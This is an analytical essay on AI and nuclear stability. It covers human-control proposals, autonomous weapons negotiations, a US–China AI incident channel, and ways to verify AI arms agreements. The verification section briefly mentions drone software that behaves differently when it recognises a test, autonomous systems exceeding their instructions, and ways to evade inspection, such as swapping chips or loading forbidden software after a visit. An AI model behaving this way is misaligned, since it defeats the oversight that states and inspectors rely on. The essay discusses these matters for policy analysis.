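A government that trusts its submarines may still fear that a cyberattack would stop the order to retaliate from reaching them. No agreement forbids such attacks. The closest commitment is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their warning systems or related communications, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement doesn't ban the interference itself, and China never joined it.

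Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed stronger rules in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times summarises their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy,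 finance and healthcare, and he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

These rules would mainly prevent accidental attacks. A general could still disable a rival's command network, as long as a person gave the order. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of cutting every link that carries the order to retaliate, Sisson's rule would not change that chance. Only a ban on all such attacks would reassure a government that its order to retaliate would get through.

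Neither government has publicly endorsed the two researchers' proposals, and a complete ban would be harder to accept. A government that hopes to limit the damage from a nuclear war wants to be able to disrupt its rival's launch orders. Intelligence services also want access to the rival's command networks to see whether it is preparing to attack. The victim can't easily tell whether an intruder's program is meant to copy messages or block them, so a rule protecting command systems would probably have to end some of the spying too.

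Countries negotiating a ban would also have to agree on which networks it covered. Where a country uses the same satellites and cables for nuclear and conventional forces, protecting them would shield its conventional forces as well. Its rival would object, and the country would have a reason to route more of its conventional military traffic through protected links. The two sides could agree to protect only dedicated nuclear networks, which would give each a reason to separate its systems. Separation would make a conventional war less dangerous even if neither side fully trusted the ban.

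### Protecting submarines and limiting interceptors

No agreement limits how navies hunt missile submarines, although a modest limit could have a large effect. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines searching for five missile submarines have about a 10 percent chance of finding all five within two months. With five attack submarines, the chance falls to about 1 percent, because halving the search effort lowers the chance of finding each missile submarine. A limit on the number of attack submarines searching would remain fairly effective even if software improved, since software can't analyze sound from water that no vessel or sensor has reached.

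A rule against sensors could leave Russia and China worse off if they had to remove their own, since Stefanick expects better sensors to favour the defender in its home waters. A zone that only the rival's anti-submarine forces had to avoid would serve them better.

The United States rejected Soviet proposals for such zones during the Cold War, and it still has reasons to object. Parts of the bastions lie in international waters, where the US Navy insists on its freedom to sail. The zones would also protect Russian and Chinese attack submarines that could later come out to threaten American ships. The United States would get little in return, because its own missile submarines rely on the open ocean and don't need a defended sea near home. The main benefit to the United States would be that Russia and China had less reason to plan to use their weapons early.

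Limits on interceptors have a better precedent. The ABM Treaty at first allowed each side up to 200, and a 1974 protocol cut this to 100 at one site. Suppose a country with 100 interceptors fires four at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting. If 100 enemy warheads survive that country's first strike, it can engage only 25, and about 76 get through. If only ten survive, fewer than one gets through on average. A cap of 100 would therefore reassure Russia more than it would reassure a country with a small arsenal, which would want a lower cap.

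China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in 2025, and a limit on missile interceptors would suit both. The United States resists because Trump has ordered a defence of the whole country. A cap of 100 interceptors would rule out the 7,800 orbital ones in CBO's estimate but allow the 44 interceptors the United States has now. An agreement might be easier while the orbital interceptors are still prototypes, because the United States would be giving up a plan rather than a working defence.

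### Autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Not all of these weapons use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because an operator still makes the decisions.

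Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns civilians, but these weapons also matter for deterrence between nuclear powers. Suppose two rivals' armed drones meet 200 times a year, and each meeting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a mistaken attack. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year would be about 18 percent, or about 2 percent if a person had to approve every shot and caught nine mistakes in ten. Few such incidents would lead to war, but one could happen during a crisis or near a base where the rival keeps nuclear weapons.

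States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Participants gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had not settled its legal status.

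Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for the weaker result. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision that most states want. In October 2026, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

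Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. The two reactions are compatible because the experts now have a mandate to write a text, but the states that opposed a binding one in 2026 can oppose it again in 2028.

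Military powers have a practical reason to resist strict rules, such as a requirement that a human approve each attack. If an enemy jams the radio links of 60 drones out of 100, only 40 can receive an operator's approval, but all 100 can continue if they are able to choose targets themselves. The requirement would therefore prevent more than half of the drones from attacking, and the loss would be greatest in heavily jammed battles, where the army needed them most.

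The United States has preferred voluntary standards. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to test military AI systems thoroughly, train the people who use them to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon. An early version also included a provision on human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed it before other countries endorsed the declaration.

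A promise to test military software can reduce accidents even without a treaty, because a careful military benefits from keeping it whatever others do. It does less to reassure an opponent, who can't see the tests. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy also lacks the support of Russia and China, the two countries whose forces the United States is most likely to face in a nuclear crisis.

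### Learning from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast them with arms control, which sets limits. They suspect it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out how they want to use AI. They also draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who pointed out that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and that it may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

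The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is one of the best-known examples. American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement required captains to keep out of each other's formations, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. It also required pilots to be cautious. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Neither side gave up a ship, and the navies continued to follow each other.

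The ban on mock attacks also made real hostility easier to recognise. Suppose a crew expects a real attack in 1 percent of encounters during a crisis, always with guns aimed first. If the other navy also aims its guns as harassment in 20 percent of the harmless encounters, aimed guns mean an attack about 5 percent of the time. If the agreement cuts that harassment to 2 percent, the figure rises to about 34 percent. War on the Rocks makes the general point that a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as early warning. But a captain who aims his guns by mistake is in more danger than before, because the other crew has better reason to believe him hostile.

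Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could require uncrewed ships and aircraft to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance from crewed vessels and avoid movements that look like the start of an attack. Some of these rules are easier to program into a drone than to teach to a human captain. It is harder to decide how a crew should respond when a drone breaks them, since the drone may be faulty, hacked or following orders.

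The United States and China have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their militaries met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 to review how well both sides had followed them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. Officials could add uncrewed vehicles to either agenda without setting up new talks.

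Confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself and take the place of practical results.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Biden. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On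 AI* (2026) are nearly the same, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

The channel was not yet working in early November. In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Apart from the Trump–Xi understanding, the public results since September were one meeting, a plan for another and a promise to build the channel.

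An incident channel is useful only if the other side has reason to believe the messages sent through it. Suppose an American AI system disrupts a Chinese warning network, and China thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. The United States sends a message that it was an accident. If it would send that message after 90 percent of real accidents and 60 percent of deliberate attacks, China's estimate should fall only to about 61 percent. But if the message comes with computer records, and the United States could send both after 90 percent of real accidents but fake the records and send both after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate should fall to about 21 percent.

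A government can send such records only if it has them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord that six technology firms signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing problems, but not to reporting them to regulators by any deadline. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the responsibility and some lack the technical skill. Much of that skill is in research institutes that can't demand a company's internal records.

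Speed is another problem. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline, because one country's automated defence might respond to suspicious activity and the other might mistake that response for an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing hotline. She notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that Chinese officers won't speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

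If two automated systems can exchange an attack and a counterattack every minute, 60 exchanges could take place in an hour, long before anyone in Beijing was authorised to use the hotline. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a few standard messages in advance, such as "we are investigating", and authorising duty officers to send them. They could also allow automated defences to disconnect their own networks but require a person's approval before striking back. The second measure would slow the exchange enough to give officials time to use the hotline.

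The choice of officials also limits what the dialogue can do. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead it, normally handle trade, whereas an attack on a warning system would concern the armed forces. China's foreign ministry has assigned AI policy to its arms-control department, and the United States divides responsibility for it among several agencies. Tying AI to trade may help because both leaders pay attention to trade talks, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over chips. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

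### Would limits punish the more careful side?

The most common American objection to limits is that the more careful country would lose its advantage, because it would obey the rules, test its software and wait for people to decide while its rival cheated or acted faster. Trump has said "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead". Liao says China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

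The objection is stronger for some limits than for others. Suppose a limit is worth 5 to a country if both sides keep it. If the limit covers battlefield drones, the country might lose 30 if its rival cheated, because its own drones would fail under jamming and the rival's would not. It should then accept the limit only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 14 percent. If the limit requires human control over nuclear use, the country might lose only 1 if its rival cheated, and could accept the limit as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 83 percent.

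A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack loses little by pledging to keep humans in control of them, because it doesn't need to retaliate within minutes. If a rival automates its forces, the risk of an accidental attack rises, but automating the response would only add a second machine that could make a mistake. The United States adopted its 2022 policy of human control without waiting for China, which suggests that it saw little to lose. A government that expects a first strike to destroy most of its weapons could lose much more by waiting for a person to decide. It has a serious objection to such a pledge, and may have to protect its submarines or command links first.

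Careful testing can also be a military advantage. An untested system may fire on its own side, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003, or fail the first time an enemy tries to deceive it. Schelling's argument for improving a rival's warning system also applies here, and exchanging methods for testing warning software would be an inexpensive way to do so. But the same methods could also help a rival build more reliable weapons, so the two sides would have to choose carefully what to share.

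The objection also holds only if both governments agree on which of them is the careful one. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Beijing warns that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. If each government expects the other to break its word, both will reject limits that would have made them safer.

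## Detecting violations of an AI arms agreement

Cold War negotiators found ways to detect cheating on missile limits, but much of what they relied on is missing for software.

### What made missiles countable

Intercontinental missiles in silos are large, expensive and always in the same place, so a country can count them by satellite. This was not always possible with Soviet missiles, because in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for spacecraft and missiles. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, it wanted to inspect both military and civilian launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Americans had stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on SALT I.

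*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the change to the rockets, because missiles had moved into silos while space rockets had grown larger and still needed liquid fuel and well-known launch sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites instead. Both probably helped, but the change in the rockets matters more for AI, because a better camera is useful only if the permitted and forbidden objects look different.

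Mobile missiles were harder to count from space, so the INF Treaty needed inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth and radar technology. It later proposed close monitoring of a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

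New START combined satellites with data exchanges and inspections. Each side declared what it had at each base, and the other side's inspectors checked some of the declarations. A few visits can be enough to catch cheating if the inspectors choose the bases. If a country hides extra missiles at five of its 50 bases and inspectors pick ten at random, they have a 69 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five. But inspections need the host's continuing consent. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

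### Why software is harder to check

An agreement might let drones search for tanks but not for nuclear missile launchers. The permitted and forbidden drones could have the same airframe, camera and chip, and differ only in their software. The owner could show inspectors the permitted software, keep the forbidden version on a memory stick, and install it after the inspectors left. Counting the drones would show only how many could run the forbidden version.

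Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many unrelated secrets. Five technologies had both problems: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970. States agreed on limits for only one of them, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

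The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. It also feared that inspections would expose secrets about its other space systems.

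Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for the same reasons. Their argument is convincing for a general limit, but some narrower limits may be easier to check. Their study includes nuclear technology, where the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. States accepted inspections anyway, partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. A data centre that only trains very large models might be a similar case, but one that also serves banks, hospitals and the army would not be.

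### Catching a violation in time

Breakout means leaving or secretly breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. If monitors have a 30 percent chance of finding a continuing violation each year, their chance of finding it within t years is 1 − 0.7^t.

| Time needed for breakout | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.7% |
| 3 months | 9% |
| 1 year | 30% |
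| 3 years | 66% |
| 5 years | 83% |

Monitors would need an almost 99 percent chance of detecting a year-long violation to have a 66 percent chance of catching a three-month breakout. The other side also needs time to respond. If building a countermeasure takes a year, a three-year breakout must be detected within its first two years, and the chance of detecting it in time falls to 51 percent.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship "from one source or another". The same governments gave up on limiting military aircraft, partly because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Reprogramming a drone is faster still, but collecting the data to train a good targeting program, or building a large data centre, may take months or years.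 An agreement that limits these slower steps gives monitors more time to detect a violation.

The formula also assumes that every year brings an independent chance of detection. But the 30 percent may instead be the chance that the monitors' methods can detect this kind of cheating at all. If so, the chance of detection would still be only 30 percent after three years, or after ten.

### How much inspection a state can accept

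A state could improve the monitors' chances by opening its bases and laboratories. Coe and Vaynman built a model to explain why states so often refuse. One state may try to arm in secret, and the other watches it. Each attempt costs k and has a probability λ of producing the new weapon. If the attempt has not succeeded, the watching state has a probability τ of noticing it. G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with being caught, and S is the most that the other state could offer for keeping the agreement. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the first state complies if

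[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the agreement ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain. With S at 50, G at 120 and k at 2, a 10 percent chance of success requires τ to be at least 11 percent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, τ must be at least 30 percent, so quicker breakout requires much closer monitoring.

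Closer monitoring can also help an attacker, as the Soviet Union argued when it opposed Open Skies. If monitoring reveals too much, the watching state may prefer to use the information rather than keep the agreement. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to detect cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being watched. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always agree if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. They therefore see the side effects of inspection as a bigger obstacle than mistrust.

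Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war fits this explanation. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have revealed how to reach him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of this office and of his palaces. American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Britain had a simpler reason to resist inspections in the early 1930s, when its military stocks were so low that a minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

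Coe and Vaynman's theory explains these refusals well, but governments can change their minds about how dangerous an inspection is. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their officers opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

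A targeting program is especially hard to inspect because, as with a voluntary demonstration, a test of what it can find also shows what it misses. Suppose A's inspectors give B's program 200 pictures of A's mobile launchers, and it misses every launcher under a certain kind of net. A can then use the same net to hide its tanks, which the agreement allows B to look for. B, meanwhile, could use the new pictures to train a better program.

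The factory sensor designed for the INF Treaty avoided this kind of problem. A neutral laboratory could test a targeting program in secret and report only whether the program found more than, say, 5 percent of the launchers. Both sides would have to trust the laboratory, though, and they have a reason not to, because the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. B could also hand over an older version of its program.

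### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which would be difficult to find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a register of chips, data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips, which inspectors would check through random visits. A few large companies own most of the advanced chips, so a first census could probably find nearly all of them, but it could not rule out a secret government data centre.

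A chip count gives a rough measure of how much computing power a state has for training. It is a much poorer guide to the use of finished models, which may run on only a few chips, or on a single chip aboard a drone. Aarne and Petrie expect better algorithms to let people do more with fewer chips, but they think monitoring the largest users is enough, because those users will stay ahead and can defend against everyone else. This argument is weaker for nuclear deterrence, because a program that can find most of a rival's launchers is dangerous even if better programs exist elsewhere.

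A rival that has threatened to sabotage AI projects could use the register as a list of targets.

Inspectors inside a data centre could check that the chips match the register and that nobody has tampered with them. But they would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. Electricity use, heat and network traffic provide only clues. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, controls built into the chips, and inspectors on site. If these were not enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This is much easier than checking what the chips are computing, but the owner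 would lose all legitimate uses of them.

### Chips that report or limit their own use

Aarne and Petrie propose adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a casing that would reveal or resist tampering. The processor would produce statements about the chip's work that outsiders could verify. For example, a data centre could prove that it had not trained any model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else about its models. Even a military data centre with no outside connections could release this one statement. If the hardware worked, it would ease the conflict between transparency and security, because a rival would learn little beyond whether the state had complied.

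A chip that only reports how it is used can't stop a violation, because its owner can stop providing the reports and use it for anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore also consider chips that would not run forbidden computations. To break the agreement, a state would then have to defeat the protection or make new chips. If this lengthened breakout from a week to a year, the chance of detection in the earlier table would rise from 0.7 percent to 30 percent.

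Neither kind of chip can reliably tell what a computation is for. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip would have difficulty determining whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The hardware is therefore better suited to verifying a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on searching for missile launchers.

States would also need to trust the hardware. A government might suspect the country that designed the guarantee processor of building in a secret way to control it. One solution is to use two processors, each made by a different bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs don't match.

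Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of new chips. If 1,000 chips are compromised and inspectors examine one in every 1,000 chips, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that is compromised. If only 100 are compromised, the chance is about 10 percent. Sampling would work best against a large secret training project. It would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, which might require only one compromised chip. A state that discovered a flaw in the design might be able to unlock many chips at once, while its rivals remained bound by the rules.

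Guarantee processors are still a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie call their use in weapons speculative. More capable AI may also be good at finding flaws in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very hard to build verification that such AI can't defeat, and lists mechanisms that need research well before anyone relies on them.

### Testing weapons and separating launch systems

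If an agreement required a person to approve each attack, inspectors could choose 50 drones at random, put targets in front of them, and see whether the drones waited for approval. This would catch a careless violation, but not a program that behaved differently when it recognised a test, or one that the army loaded after the inspection. Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of each drone's program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint is the same at the next visit, the same file is on the drone, but another one may have been there in between.

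Aarne and Petrie suggest putting their special chips in drones, but they don't know how to stop an army from replacing them with ordinary chips when a war begins. If each replacement took an hour, 500 technicians could convert 5,000 drones in ten hours. The special chips could still reduce the risk of a mistaken attack in peacetime.

Physical separation is easier to inspect than software. An agreement could ban any data link between nuclear launch systems and networks that use AI, so that a person would have to carry each order from one to the other. Inspectors could follow the cables and look for radio equipment to establish that a launch centre had no such link on the day of the visit. Adding one later would take more work than changing a file. However, inspectors could not establish what the officers had read on an AI system's screen before sending the order. They would also learn which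 cables to cut, so few governments would let a rival inspect a working launch centre. A government might show an unused copy instead, which would demonstrate the design but not prove that the working centres followed it.

For technologies as hard to inspect as AI, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. A ship's crew can film a drone that comes too close, whatever software it is running. The drawback is that the other side can respond only after the violation. That may be acceptable for a near miss at sea, but a rule against disarming strikes would be worthless if the strike itself was the first evidence of a violation.

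### The race between hiding and detecting

AI could help monitors search satellite images for undeclared data centres, or use trade records to identify companies that buy chips on behalf of a government. It could also help a state that is violating the agreement forge those records. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar race between states that want to build nuclear weapons in secret and the inspectors and intelligence services trying to catch them.

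The model gives hiding a score, P, and detection a score, D. At the start P is 20 and D is 50. P rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and other technologies that a secret programme could use. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

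The chance of detecting a secret programme is 98 percent when the detection score is ten points above the hiding score, 55 percent when the scores are equal, and 12 percent when the hiding score is ten points higher. The result therefore depends mainly on when the hiding score overtakes the detection score. Allison and Herzog assume that states start an average of 0.05 secret programmes a year, or one every 20 years. They base this partly on the number of programmes discovered since 1991, which excludes any that stayed secret.

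The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within 10 years. The usual improvements add 5 points to D in year 3 and 4 in year 7. The larger improvements add 12 points in year 1 and 10 in each of years 3 and 6, and make detection more sensitive to a lead.

| Time for hiding technology to double at first | Usual improvements in detection | Larger, earlier improvements |
|---|---|---|
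| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

In the first row, with the usual improvements, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years. In the remaining 3.7 years, states start an average of 0.05 × 3.7 programmes, of which about 90 percent escape detection. That gives an average of 0.17 undetected programmes and a 16 percent chance of at least one. Allison and Herzog also consider what happens if poor detection tempts more states to start programmes. In the fastest case, the chance of at least one undetected programme rises to 76 percent with the usual improvements and 59 percent with the larger ones.

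In the model, early investment in detection works well if AI advances at a moderate pace. If it advances very fast, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. The model is intended to compare policies, not to forecast.

The advantage of hiding comes largely from the assumption that P grows smoothly while D rises in a few steps and then stops. If D followed the same kind of curve at the same rate, it would stay ahead of P throughout, although its lead would shrink as both approached the ceiling. The most encouraging result, 0.3 percent, also depends on ending the calculation at ten years. Under the model's formula, P would overtake D about four months later unless governments improved detection again.

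The model also gives inspectors only one chance to detect each programme. If they had even a 10 percent chance each year, they would find a five-year programme 41 percent of the time. Allowing for repeated chances could matter a great deal for nuclear weapons, since a state that builds them secretly usually needs years to produce the material, but it would matter much less for a state that only has to load forbidden software onto its drones.

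Detection would probably also start out weaker under an AI agreement, because software leaves fewer physical traces than a nuclear plant. If D started at 25 instead of 50, P would overtake it in little more than a year, even at the slowest growth in the table. With the usual improvements, the chance of at least one undetected violation in ten years would be about one in three, assuming states tried to cheat as rarely as in the nuclear model.
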